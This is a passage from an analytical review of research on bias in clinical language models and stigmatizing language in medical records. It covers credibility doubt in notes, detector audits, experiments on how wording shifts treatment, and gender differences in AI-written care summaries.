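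Some of these findings may not be harms. The model gave the unflattering word "agitated" a lower probability for Black men and women than for White men. The audit classes this as demeaning, along with the higher probability it found for Hispanic and Asian men. If both raising and lowering the probability of an unflattering word count as demeaning, almost any difference would qualify. The lower probability of "refused" is also hard to class as a harm, since a model that is less likely than its training notes to describe Black patients as refusing care is arguably an improvement on those notes. The audit has a stronger case with "requested" and "agreed", which were less likely for Black men and women. These words describe patients taking part in decisions about their care, so a model that assigns them a lower probability for one group portrays that group as more passive.

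The comparison with the training notes uses only the direction of each difference, however small. "Agitated" appears 4.62 times per 10,000 words for Black patients and 4.38 times for White patients. The audit treats this as a higher rate for Black patients and so counts the model's result as a contradiction. The published rates also suggest that the word counts come from a small sample. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76, as it would be if their sample contained about 2,100 words. By the same reasoning, the sample for Black patients had about 13,000 words, in which "agitated" appeared six times. If it had appeared five times, the rate would have been lower than for White patients, and the model's result would have agreed with the notes.

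If the direction of every word-frequency difference were random, about half of the 32 findings would be contradictions, and 21 or more would be contradictions about 5.5% of the time. That calculation generously treats the findings as independent, even though they aren't, because the audit uses the same word counts for Black men and Black women.

The number 32 is in doubt. Elsewhere the audit refers to 17 significant findings, and its lists of significant results contain 17. Its comparison with the notes includes words such as "cooperative", which appears on neither list, so the 32 probably include differences that were not significant. Leaving those out doesn't weaken the main result, since the published rates imply contradictions in 13 of the 16 significant findings that compare different races. But five of the 13 depend on differences of less than 0.25 appearances per 10,000 words. The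 audit also reports that all 17 findings remained significant after a correction for multiple testing. Two of them have a P value of .050, which could remain significant only if every test in the set had been significant, and some were not.

Even a firm contradiction would not show that the association originated in the model. The audit sorted the notes by the race recorded in the hospital's database, but ClinicalBERT learned only from the text. If a note never mentions that the patient is Black, the model cannot connect its wording with Black patients. ClinicalBERT was also built on a model trained on general text, so it could have acquired associations before it was trained on any notes, as SciBERT evidently did with "prison". Rebalancing the hospital notes might well fail to remove such associations, as the audit predicts, but the reason would be that they came from other data.

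### Do association scores predict unequal errors?

Measuring a model's associations requires only the model and some sentences, whereas measuring recall by group requires data from patients whose diagnoses and backgrounds are known. If association scores predicted recall gaps, hospitals could use them as an early warning.

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested, outside medicine, whether unequal errors rise and fall with the associations in fixed word embeddings. They strengthened or weakened these associations in English and Spanish embeddings, then trained programs on each version to detect hate speech or to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Across hundreds of trained models, they found no reliable relationship between the associations and the errors. The correlation was moderately positive in a few conditions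 and absent or negative in most. The researchers advise measuring errors in the application itself.

Some later work found a closer connection when the two measurements had more in common. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with association scores based on the same words as the task. Correlations were now moderate to high for the pronoun task but remained weak or absent for hate speech. Even embeddings with an association score of zero left a gap of about 0.1 in F1 on the pronoun task. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a measure that had correlated strongly with unequal performance no longer did so when taken on a different dataset from the task (r² = 0.025). *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared five language models and found that some association measures tracked bias in a task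 based on people's biographies much better than others.

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, explain why the link may be weak. Association scores are based on words that refer to a group, while performance gaps often appear in text that members of the group write. People do not necessarily write much about their own group, so correcting a model's associations with the word "women" may do little for women who use the model. Across 13 models, including several versions of BERT, the researchers found no consistent relationship between gender association scores and how well each model predicted the word choices of men and women.

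This explanation suits the depression detectors, which read what people write about themselves, but it is less reassuring for hospital notes, which staff write about patients. If a note states the patient's race, an association with that word could affect the prediction. *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine* (2023) argues, without testing the claim, that learned associations may partly explain unequal accuracy in clinical predictions, particularly when notes describe some patients in negative or pathologising language.

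Some experimental evidence supports a causal link. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of Representation and Allocation Harms in Contrastive Learning*, found that models that learn by comparing examples tend to merge an underrepresented group with a similar, larger one. In a set of online biographies, female attorneys' embeddings were slightly closer to those of female paralegals than to those of male attorneys. The researchers attribute part of the models' later classification errors to this merging. However, they use "representation harm" to mean a model's failure to keep groups apart, which is closer to erasure than to linking a group with an insult or a disease.

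Newer language models often make decisions from written instructions, without a separate classifier. According to *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), some studies have found stronger links between associations and behaviour when models follow instructions or write summaries. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) found little sign of such a link when it tested eight recent models with Chilean surnames that suggest high social status. When forced to guess, seven of the eight models linked these names with prestigious schools and universities significantly more than they did common names. But the names barely changed the models' scores for otherwise identical applicants for jobs, fellowships, university places or legal aid. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association but showed almost no difference in its decisions. Across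 the models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20, but with only eight models the true value could be anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive.

The closest clinical evidence is *CLIMB*, by Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024), who are not the team behind *Hurtful Words*. They measured how unevenly 13 language models linked diagnoses with names typical of each sex and ethnic group. They also gave the models 199 real records of White men and checked whether recall of the diagnoses changed when the record said the patient was a woman. LLaMA2 Chat 13B had the most uneven associations by sex, but its recall fell by only 2%. BioMistral's associations were less than half as uneven, and its recall fell by 21%.

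The researchers did not calculate a correlation between how uneven a model's associations were by sex and how much its recall changed, but their published figures give one of about −0.4. Models with more uneven associations changed slightly less, if anything. With 13 models, that could easily be chance, and none of the changes in recall was statistically significant. Three of the medically trained models found so few diagnoses that their percentage changes mean little.

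## Classifiers that look for stigmatizing language in medical records

Hospital staff write the notes used to train ClinicalBERT and similar models, and researchers can also study these notes for signs of bias. They build classifiers that flag stigmatizing language, meaning wording that blames, stereotypes or casts doubt on a patient, and compare how often it appears in different groups' records. These classifiers assess the staff's wording instead of the patient's health.

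### Blame, doubt and testimonial injustice

A few stigmatizing words, such as "junkie", are plain insults. Most are ordinary words that carry a judgement only in some contexts. Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, contrast a patient who "declined" a procedure after hearing the risks with one who "refused to cooperate again". Chen, Alfred and Cohen (2025), in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*, use a list of five patterns from earlier research:

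- questioning the patient's credibility ("claims pain is 10/10")
- disapproving of the patient's reasoning or self-care
- stereotyping, for instance by quoting a patient's bad grammar
- portraying the patient as difficult
- stressing the doctor's authority over the patient

Doctors have a duty to record that a patient isn't taking a medicine, but a small change in phrasing may determine whether the record is also judgmental.

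The first pattern is what Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) calls testimonial injustice, in which a listener's prejudice leads them to believe a speaker less. Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, looked for two forms of doubt in medical notes. Clinicians can question a patient's sincerity with words such as "insists", "claims" and "adamant". They can question a patient's competence with "poor historian", medical jargon for someone who gives an unclear account of their own illness. Doubt can also be subtler, as when a clinician writes "she says she has a headache", which commits them to less than "she has a headache". *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools* (2025) calls words that have this effect "doubt markers" or "evidentials".

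### Thirteen million notes

Beach and colleagues analysed 13,065,081 notes that 12,027 clinicians wrote about 1,537,587 adults between 2016 and 2023. The notes came from emergency medicine, internal medicine, surgery, and obstetrics and gynaecology at a five-hospital health system in the mid-Atlantic United States.

To build the classifier, the researchers collected more than 10,000 excerpts containing possibly stigmatizing terms, 2,337 of which included a term about credibility. At least two people read each excerpt and decided whether the term cast doubt on the patient. "He insists he has stopped drinking" counted, but "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist" did not, because it makes the patient sound demanding rather than untruthful. The readers agreed closely (Krippendorff's α of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then trained a version of BERT on 70% of the excerpts,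 used 20% to refine it and kept 10% for testing. Its accuracy was 92%. The researchers left out evidentials and quotation marks, which often express no doubt.

0.82% of notes contained language undermining the patient's credibility, and 0.26% contained language supporting it, such as "good historian". The table gives odds ratios for each kind of wording compared with notes about White patients, adjusted for the patient's characteristics and the clinical setting. Because the wording is rare, these odds ratios are close to ratios of rates.

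| | Black patients | Hispanic patients | Asian patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any doubt about credibility | 1.29 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Doubt about sincerity | 1.16 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Doubt about competence | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Support for credibility | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.30 |

The main result, 1.29, has a 95% confidence interval of 1.27 to 1.32, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The absolute gap is small. Based on the published counts, before adjustment, 1.09% of notes about Black patients and 0.72% of notes about White patients were flagged, a difference of 37 notes in every 10,000. But because patients accumulate notes, there are about 11 flagged notes for every 100 Black patients and 6 for every 100 White patients, and one such note may be enough to influence later readers. Beach and colleagues also think their short list of explicit terms catches only a fraction of the doubt doctors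 express.

### Prejudice or confounding

Beach and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence of racial bias among clinicians as a group, but make no claim about any individual clinician who uses these words. The main alternative explanation is confounding, in which some other difference between the patient groups produces the difference in wording.

Other factors that the study measured account for nearly half of the excess odds. The unadjusted odds ratio of 1.55 fell to 1.46 after adjustment for age, gender, insurance and use of an interpreter, and to 1.29 after further adjustment for substance use disorder, severe mental illness, department and type of clinician. The study did not adjust for dementia, delirium or intoxication, any of which could make a patient's account hard to follow.

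Such a factor would have to be distributed quite unevenly to explain all of the remaining disparity. Suppose that delirium made doubtful wording ten times as likely, and that 5% of notes about White patients concerned someone who was delirious. Nearly 10% of notes about Black patients would then have to concern someone who was delirious to produce an odds ratio of 1.29. So large a difference in one condition seems unlikely, though several smaller differences could add up. The adjustment may also have removed too much of the disparity. If doctors diagnose substance use disorder more readily in Black patients, part of the bias is in the diagnosis, and adjusting for the diagnosis hides that part.

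Terms about drug-seeking or narcotic-seeking were less common in notes about Black patients than in notes about other patients, although every other term that undermined credibility was more common. Beach and colleagues suspect that doctors know the stereotype behind these phrases and avoid them. It may also be that more of the other patients asked for prescription opioids, which would have given doctors more occasion to use these phrases. The data aren't sufficient to distinguish between the two explanations.

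The researchers' explanation of the results for Asian patients is also untested. They suggest that doctors expect a poor history from patients they see as foreign, and so praise a clear one. Prejudice can then explain both more doubt about one group and more praise for another, so the theory is hard to refute with word counts. The label "poor historian" may also reflect the doctor's poor questions more than the patient's answers, although communicating worse with Black patients would be a failing too.

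Prejudice probably explains some of the remaining gap, given the gap's size and its consistency across most of the terms. But testimonial injustice depends on why the listener doubts the speaker, and the classifier can detect only that a doctor expressed doubt.

### From keywords to language models

Most detectors first search the notes for terms on a list, then use a classifier to label each use as stigmatizing or not based on the surrounding words. Sun and colleagues published an early example in 2022, using notes on about 18,500 patients at a Chicago hospital. According to McKnight's, Black patients had 2.54 times the likelihood of having at least one negative descriptor, such as "resistant" or "noncompliant", in their history and physical notes. The classifier was a logistic regression with an F1 score of 0.935.

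Harrigian, Zirikly and colleagues (2023), in *Characterization of Stigmatizing Language in Medical Records*, developed the models that Beach and colleagues later used. To test how much the surrounding words matter, they compared two approaches on notes from Johns Hopkins. A program that ignored context and gave each credibility term its most common label had an F1 score of 0.67, averaged over the categories, while a BERT model that used context scored 0.89. The BERT model scored only 0.70 on notes from a Boston hospital, compared with 0.78 for a model trained on that hospital's notes. Some of its mistakes involved descriptions of relatives, which are common in the Boston hospital's intensive care notes because the patients often can't speak for themselves.

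Newer detectors prompt a large language model to judge the text, with few or no labelled examples. Chen and colleagues tried this on 5,043 of the Boston sentences. When the prompt asked only whether the text conveyed stigma, five models had an average F1 score of 0.75. A program that flagged every sentence would score 0.78, because 64% of the sentences were stigmatizing. A prompt that named the suspect term and described the five patterns raised the average to 0.84. The best model reached 0.90 with 32 labelled examples, close to the 0.93 of a conventional model trained on 3,543.

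The settings can matter more than the choice of method. Xavier and colleagues ran two sizes of Meta's open model Llama on 3,643 notes, 49% of which human readers had labelled stigmatizing. Without examples in the prompt, the smaller model found as few as 2% of the stigmatizing notes. With six examples, the larger model found 94% but also wrongly flagged 53% of the other notes. A hospital would conclude that about 1% of its notes were stigmatizing if it used the first configuration, and 73% if it used the second. Most of the difference came from adding examples. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, never changed the share of stigmatizing notes found by more than ten percentage points.

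*Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* (Sethi, Caskey and colleagues, 2026) compares a keyword search in addiction care with a Llama model either prompted with guidelines or trained on labelled notes. The table gives F1 scores averaged over stigmatizing and other notes.

| | All test notes | Only notes containing a listed term | Wisconsin notes, 0.72% stigmatizing |
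|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Prompted with guidelines | 0.89 | 0.69 | not tested |
| Trained on labelled notes | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The drop in the last column is mostly due to how rare stigmatizing wording is. On a Wisconsin sample with equal numbers of stigmatizing and other notes, the trained model scored 0.98. The two Wisconsin scores imply that it wrongly flagged only about 1.3% of acceptable notes. But there were 138 acceptable notes for every stigmatizing one, so roughly two in three of its flags were wrong. A doctor who received these alerts might soon start ignoring them.

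The language models in these three studies had at most 9 billion parameters and ran on the researchers' own machines. Chen and colleagues could not use commercial services under the terms for using the Boston data. Today's leading models would probably do better, but hospitals would need a way to use them without exposing patients' records.

### When misgendering counts as stigma

The size of a disparity can depend heavily on what researchers count. In *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026) studied gender-expansive patients, whose gender identity or expression falls outside the conventional male and female categories, including transgender and nonbinary people. They searched the Boston hospital's records for terms such as "transgender", checked the results by hand, and found 366 notes about these patients. They compared these notes with 388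 about other patients, chosen to be roughly similar in race, age and language.

The researchers labelled all 754 notes and analysed them twice, once counting misgendering (such as calling a transgender woman "he") as stigma and once without.

| | Misgendering counted | Misgendering not counted |
|---|---|---|
| Stigma in gender-expansive patients' notes | 62.3% | 41.8% |
| Stigma in other patients' notes | 25.5% | 25.5% |
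| Adjusted odds ratio | 4.87 | 2.12 |

Misgendering was the only stigmatizing language in 75 of the gender-expansive patients' notes. The researchers looked for it only in that group's notes, so counting it arguably makes the comparison unequal, but leaving it out ignores a harm just because other patients seldom suffer it. A count without misgendering better shows whether staff use ordinary judgemental language more often about these patients, while a count that includes it better shows how much stigma their records contain. Even the count that includes it is probably too low, because the researchers counted misgendering only when the same note made the patient's gender identity clear.

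The odds ratio of 2.12 is less reliable than the one in Beach and colleagues' study, because Xue and colleagues did not adjust for mental illness or substance use and their search was more likely to find notes in which staff discussed gender openly. They caution that both the percentages and the odds ratios may be higher in their sample than among gender-expansive patients generally.

### Auditing the detector

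A detector of stigmatizing language measures a representational harm, but it can also make more mistakes about one group than another. Xue and colleagues checked for this on 151 held-out notes. When misgendering counted as stigmatizing language, their best model missed 10 of 45 stigmatizing notes about gender-expansive patients and 3 of 20 about other patients. It wrongly flagged 7 of 27 acceptable notes about gender-expansive patients and 6 of 59 about other patients.

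A standard BERT model did much worse on false positives, with 14 of 27 against 5 of 59. It may have learned to treat any mention of a transgender identity as a sign of stigma, since most such notes in its training data were labeled stigmatizing. When misgendering did not count as stigma, the best model's gap in false positives fell from 16 points to under 4, and its recall gap fell from 7 points to about 1.

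Using separate thresholds for the two groups also narrowed the gaps, with almost no loss of accuracy for the best model. But as with the opioid screener, this requires knowing which group each patient belongs to, and hospitals often record gender identity badly or not at all.

Chen and colleagues audited their detectors by sex, age and race. Conventionally trained models had average recall gaps of 4.6 points by race and 7.7 by age, while the prompted models' average gaps were no more than 1.3 points. The researchers conclude that prompting is fairer, but the racial comparison is weak evidence for this because the data contained only 69 stigmatizing sentences about Asian patients. With so few, chance alone could produce a gap of about four points, and would usually produce a larger gap than the prompted models showed. The age gap is harder to attribute to chance, since the smallest age group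 had 303 such sentences.

If a detector misses more of the stigmatizing language about one group, it can hide the disparity it is supposed to measure. Suppose 10% of one group's notes and 15% of another's are stigmatizing, and the detector finds 90% of the stigmatizing notes in the first group and 60% in the second. If it has no false positives, it flags 9% of the notes in each group, and the hospital appears to treat the two groups alike.

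False positives can create an apparent disparity just as easily when the wording is rare. Suppose that 0.8% of notes in both groups contain wording that undermines the patient's credibility, and that a classifier finds 90% of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other notes about White patients and 0.3% of those about Black patients, the measured odds ratio is about 1.24, close to the one Beach and colleagues report. They assumed that their classifier was equally accurate for every race but did not test this.

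Some indirect evidence supports the assumption. Harrigian and colleagues tried to predict patients' race from the model's representation of the flagged terms, but their predictions were no better than those made from basic facts such as the term itself and the medical specialty. If doctors use "insists" in the same way about everyone, only more often about some, a classifier is unlikely to misread one group's notes more often than another's. Labelling a few thousand notes from each group would test the assumption more directly.

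Unequal errors would matter more if hospitals used detectors to correct records. The protocol *Identifying and Reducing Stigmatizing Language in Home Health Care* describes a planned system that would rephrase such language without changing its meaning. If the detector often missed stigmatizing language about one group, that group would receive fewer corrections. That would be an allocative harm, and the representational harm would remain. Mistaken flags could also do harm. Chen and colleagues warn that doctors might write vaguely or omit relevant details to avoid them. Xue and colleagues gave priority to equalising false positives because their tool was meant for auditing. For patients, a missed insult is probably worse than an unnecessary query to the doctor, especially if later readers treat them differently because of the insult.

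### Who decides what is stigmatizing

There is no standard list of stigmatizing terms. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language Lexicons* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four published lists, which had 321 different terms between them. Only 45 appeared on more than one list, and only "unwilling", "noncompliant" and "nonadherent" appeared on all four.

This disagreement helps explain why estimates of the problem's frequency vary so much. Beach and colleagues found credibility-undermining terms in 0.82% of notes. An earlier study, described in Medical Economics' *Stigmatizing language used more often in admission notes for Black patients*, found that 2.5% of notes contained language that blames patients, marks them as "other" or suggests danger. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched for 251 terms in notes that AI tools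 had drafted from recorded consultations. They found a match in 21.4% of the drafted sections, and in 24.0% after doctors edited them.

But "control" and "believes" made up more than half of the matches in the drafts, and "control" is not stigmatizing in a note that a patient's blood pressure is under control. The doctors' edits are more informative than the totals. Doctors added "refused" to 109 sections and removed it from 12, and "poor historian" was among the 30 terms they added most often.

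Even with an agreed list of terms, someone has to judge whether each use is stigmatizing. A clinician and two research assistants labelled the sentences for Harrigian and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues reused the Boston labels. In the study of gender-expansive patients' notes, two of the three authors did the labelling. An addiction specialist settled the difficult cases for Sethi and colleagues, whose most frequent stigmatizing terms included "alcohol abuse". That term was an official psychiatric diagnosis in the United States until 2013, and the staff had written their notes before then. High agreement between labellers shows that they applied a definition consistently, but patients might have chosen a different definition.

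Haldar, Bear Don't Walk and Akter (2025), in *From Context to Care*, argue that there is no single correct form of destigmatized language, because communities, and people within them, disagree. In their example, a patient mentions using tobacco in cultural ceremonies, and her note says that staff advised her on the dangers of smoking. A detector might well not flag this, yet the note arguably treats her community's practice as a bad habit. Haldar and colleagues recommend that researchers involve the affected communities and state whose views shaped the labels.

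Fairness audits also depend on these choices, because recall is calculated only from the stigma that the labellers recognised. Under Xue and colleagues' narrower definition, the 75 notes in which misgendering was the only stigma count as acceptable, so a detector could flag none of them without lowering its recall.

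## Whether the wording of a record changes the care that follows

Stigmatizing language can lower a patient's standing with everyone who reads the record, and the patient may also receive less treatment as a result. If a note says that a man "claims" to be in pain, the next doctor may believe him less and prescribe less. In that case, a representational harm has led to an allocative one. To test this, researchers need to compare the care of patients who differ only in how their notes are worded. That is hard to do in a working hospital, so most of the evidence comes from experiments with invented patients.

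### One patient, two notes

In 2018, Anna Goddu, Mary Catherine Beach and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published an experiment with 413 medical students and residents (doctors training in a specialty). Each participant read one of two notes about an invented patient, a 28-year-old Black man who has come to the emergency department (ED) with severe pain from sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Words Matter* (2018) compares some of their sentences. In the neutral note, he has 8 to 10 pain crises a year and typically needs opioids for them. In the stigmatizing note, he is "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently". His girlfriend is by his side in the neutral note, while in the other she is lying on the bed with her shoes on and wants a bus token. The researchers took the stigmatizing phrases from real records at the same medical centre.

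Participants then rated their attitudes to the patient on a scale from 7 to 35. The average was 25.1 after the neutral note and 20.3 after the stigmatizing one. The residents, about 180 of the participants, also chose a painkiller and then decided how to adjust it an hour into the story. Their choices gave a score from 2 to 7, with higher scores for stronger treatment, and the averages were 5.3 and 4.7. (The article's abstract first gave different averages, which a correction replaced later that year.)

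Of those who read the stigmatizing note, 45% thought its writer had a neutral or positive attitude to the patient. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine, even trainees who recognised the language as stigmatizing tended to think worse of the patient and treat his pain less aggressively.

The stigmatizing note differed from the neutral one in about 20 places, so a real note with one or two such phrases would probably have a smaller effect. The two notes were also not quite equivalent. One says the patient "is in obvious distress", while the other says he "appears to be in distress", which is weaker evidence of pain and might lead even an unprejudiced reader to prescribe less. The patient would still be worse off, but because the note left out information, not because the reader respected him less.

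Later experiments have mostly found similar effects on attitudes, but they provide less evidence about treatment. Sheth, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees’ Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders*, used a similar design with 366 medical students and a patient in opioid withdrawal. Students who read the stigmatizing version chose less effective treatment (P = .027), but the wording explained only 1.3% of the variation in their choices, which corresponds to a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. Students who had learned more about addiction in medical school chose better treatments, but their attitudes to patients with addiction were no better. Attitudes and treatment evidently don't always change together, so a study that measures only attitudes is weak evidence about care.

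In *Transmission of Bias in the Medical Record* (2023), 75 trainees in rehabilitation medicine read about a patient with a spinal cord injury. Those who read the stigmatizing version scored 4.8 points lower on attitudes to the patient, although their general views of disabled people did not differ from those of the other trainees. The researchers also asked about pain management but reported no result for it in the abstract.

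Doctors also describe patients aloud when they hand over at the end of a shift. Wesevich, Langan and colleagues (2024), in *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes*, played recorded handoffs to 169 trainees and tested what they remembered. The biased versions came from real handoffs about Black patients. Trainees' attitudes were again worse after biased handoffs. They answered 88% of the memory questions correctly after biased handoffs and 92% after neutral ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was much larger for handoffs that blamed the patient or the patient's mother (77% against 93%).

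Biased speech could plausibly harm a patient by making listeners forget an instruction, but the blame result may simply reflect listeners missing an instruction that sounded like a joke. One of the two blame handoffs concerned a woman with diabetes, and listeners were asked what to do if her blood sugar fell below a certain level. The answer was to let her eat. The neutral handoff said to order her a diet, whereas the biased one said she could eat "if she's bugging you". The study measured no treatment decisions, and only 23% of the trainees invited took part.

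### Language models as readers

Hospitals increasingly use language models to read notes and suggest what to do next. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stigmatizing language affects these models as it affects trainees. Beach was again among the researchers. They wrote a neutral note for each of four conditions (sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia), then replaced up to 21 phrases with versions that doubted, blamed or maligned the patient. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose among four treatment plans. The most comprehensive plan scored 100, the least comprehensive 0, and the other two 50 each.

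All nine models tended to choose less intensive care when notes contained stigmatizing language. A single stigmatizing sentence shifted the choices significantly, and more sentences shifted them further. Wording that expressed doubt had the largest effect on treatment. The shift was greatest for fibromyalgia, which no laboratory test can confirm, and smallest for sickle cell disease. The wording affected the choices far more than the patient's stated race, gender or age.

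The models also answered the attitude questionnaire, and their scores fell in every condition. These results are not enough to support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that stigmatizing language degrades a model's underlying representation of the patient. One item, for instance, is about how likely the patient is to ignore medical advice, and a record that calls him "noncompliant" is an obvious reason for a model to answer "likely".

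As in the Johns Hopkins notes, some of the replacements changed the facts. In one, "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" became "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early". The researchers also made 128 versions of each note by changing the patient's name and other personal details. They tested four underlying stories many times, so the results are consistent for those stories but may not generalise to others.

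The researchers ran the main tests with the models' step-by-step reasoning off or at its minimum. Increasing it reduced the effect in the four cases they tried but did not remove it. Asking a model to rewrite the note neutrally before deciding worked less well. That is a problem for a hospital that hopes to clean its notes automatically, although a separate program trained to detect stigma might do better.

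### Race in notes that do not mention it

A note can affect a model's decisions even if it contains no judgemental words. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) collected nurses' notes on about 28,000 patients in Boston and 30,000 in New York, all self-identified as Black or White. The researchers deleted explicit mentions of race, then trained models to predict race from the remaining text. The best model had an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Deleting the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the Boston AUROC only to 0.73.

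Some of the clues to a patient's race were medical, such as sickle cell disease and asthma in Black patients' notes. Others were religious or personal, such as "baptist", "kosher" and "husband". "Reddened" and "bruising" pointed to White patients, which worried the researchers because nurses should record skin damage in everyone and may be missing it on darker skin. A few clues described character, such as "demanding", which appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients in New York. When the researchers added a phrase calling a family "loving and caring" to a Black patient's note, one model changed its prediction to White.

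Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess the race of ten patients from redacted notes. The researchers had chosen the notes so that their model was right about four, wrong about four and unsure about two. The physicians were right 54% of the time and said about three-quarters of their answers were complete guesses. Adam and colleagues conclude that models can detect race where experts cannot, but on these notes the model would have done no better than the physicians. The survey does show that a doctor who checks a redacted note is unlikely to notice which race it suggests.

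To see whether hidden clues could affect treatment, the researchers ran a simulation:

1. Take the real notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults, with mentions of race removed.
2. Give half of them, chosen at random, an imaginary condition that calls for treatment.
3. Decide who gets treated with a built-in bias, for example by treating 80% of the White patients with the condition and 70% of the Black patients.
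4. Train a model to predict treatment from the notes and the condition, then compare its recommendations for new patients.

A 10-point gap in the training data produced a gap of about 3 points in the recommendations, and a 30-point gap produced one of nearly 10. The model had learned to associate words common in White patients' notes with treatment. It reproduced only about a third of the bias because those words identify race imperfectly.

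The notes were real, but the condition and the biased treatment decisions were simulated. The only information in a note that related to those decisions was its clues to race. A real model would also have medical reasons to rely on, and could pass on more or less of the bias. The experiment also doesn't show that a representational harm caused an allocative one. The word "kosher" isn't demeaning, but a model could use it to reproduce unequal treatment just as well as it could use "demanding". Models could therefore learn unequal treatment from the notes even if every nurse wrote respectfully.

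### The same bias as an instruction or a description

The wording of a program's output about a patient can matter as much as the wording of a doctor's notes. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 people without medical training. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to an imaginary crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described him as Black or White, and whether it said he was Muslim.

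Some participants received no advice. Others saw the output of a language model, and for some of them the researchers had deliberately trained the model to suggest the police more often for Black and Muslim men. The output was worded either as an instruction, that the model "thinks you should call for police help", or as a description, that the model had flagged the call "for risk of violence". In the descriptive version, no flag appeared when the model favoured medical help.

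The table gives the odds of calling the police for a Black man relative to a White man, and for a Muslim man relative to one whose religion the summary did not mention. A value of 1 means no difference.

| | No advice | Biased instructions | Biased flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, Black men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim men | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, Black men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
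| Non-experts, Muslim men | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the figures for biased instructions differ significantly from 1. Medical training gave little protection. Participants who received no advice showed no detectable bias, though Adam and colleagues note that stating race and religion so plainly may have made them more cautious.

A significant effect for instructions and a nonsignificant one for flags do not prove that the two effects differ. Judging by the published confidence intervals, instructions had a clearly larger effect than flags for Muslim men, but for Black men the difference could be chance. There is stronger evidence that people followed instructions more than flags. A biased instruction to call the police nearly tripled the odds that clinicians would do so (odds ratio 2.82), while a biased flag had no detectable effect (0.87).

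Flags kept decisions fair largely because people ignored them, but their main drawback is that ignored advice can't improve decisions either. Clinicians paid some attention to flags from the unbiased model (1.57), but non-experts did not respond significantly to flags from either model.

The best way to display a classifier's output therefore depends on whether the staff or the classifier is more reliable. If a hospital suspects that its classifier is biased and its staff usually decide well, a description makes it easier for them to overrule the classifier. If staff tend to overlook a group of patients and the classifier is reliable, a clear recommendation will do more good. The opioid alert in Madison combined a description with a recommendation, and staff still dismissed most of the alerts.

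Describing a patient can also cause harm that the experiment did not measure. A flag for violence implies something about the caller's character, unlike an instruction to send an ambulance, and the reader may remember the flag after making the decision. Switching from instructions to descriptions could therefore reduce allocative harm but increase representational harm. A hospital could limit both by naming the evidence instead of the type of person. For the man in the opioid validation study whose only relevant history was an old overdose, an alert could read "past heroin overdose recorded; consider asking about current use". None of these studies tested such wording, but it would let the reader see how little evidence there was.

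### Summaries of men's and women's care records

Language models now also write parts of the record. Some English councils use them to summarise long files on older people who may need help at home or a place in a care home. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether the summaries depend on the person's gender. He took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London and made a second version of each, changing only the gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Four models summarised both versions at six lengths. They were BART and T5, both from 2019, and Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, which newer models have since replaced.

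Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure. Gemma showed the most. Its summaries used about 5% more words for physical health problems when the person was a man, and 8% more for mental health. The larger differences were in particular words:

| Word in Gemma's summaries | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| "unable" | 373 | 276 |
| "complex" | 167 | 105 |
| "disabled" | 18 | 1 |
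| "despite" | 478 | 753 |
| "text" | 2,726 | 5,042 |

"Complex" usually described a medical history. "Despite" tended to introduce a remark that a woman was coping well in spite of her impairments. "Text" was common because Gemma's summaries for women often opened with a statement that the text described their needs, while its summaries for men simply stated the needs. In one pair of summaries, the man had delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "health complications". Rickman found almost no cases of Gemma inventing illnesses for the men, so the difference came from omissions from the women's summaries.

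Individual pairs are weak evidence because these models summarize the same text somewhat differently each time they run. The word counts are stronger evidence, and a repeat with about 400 invented records gave similar results.

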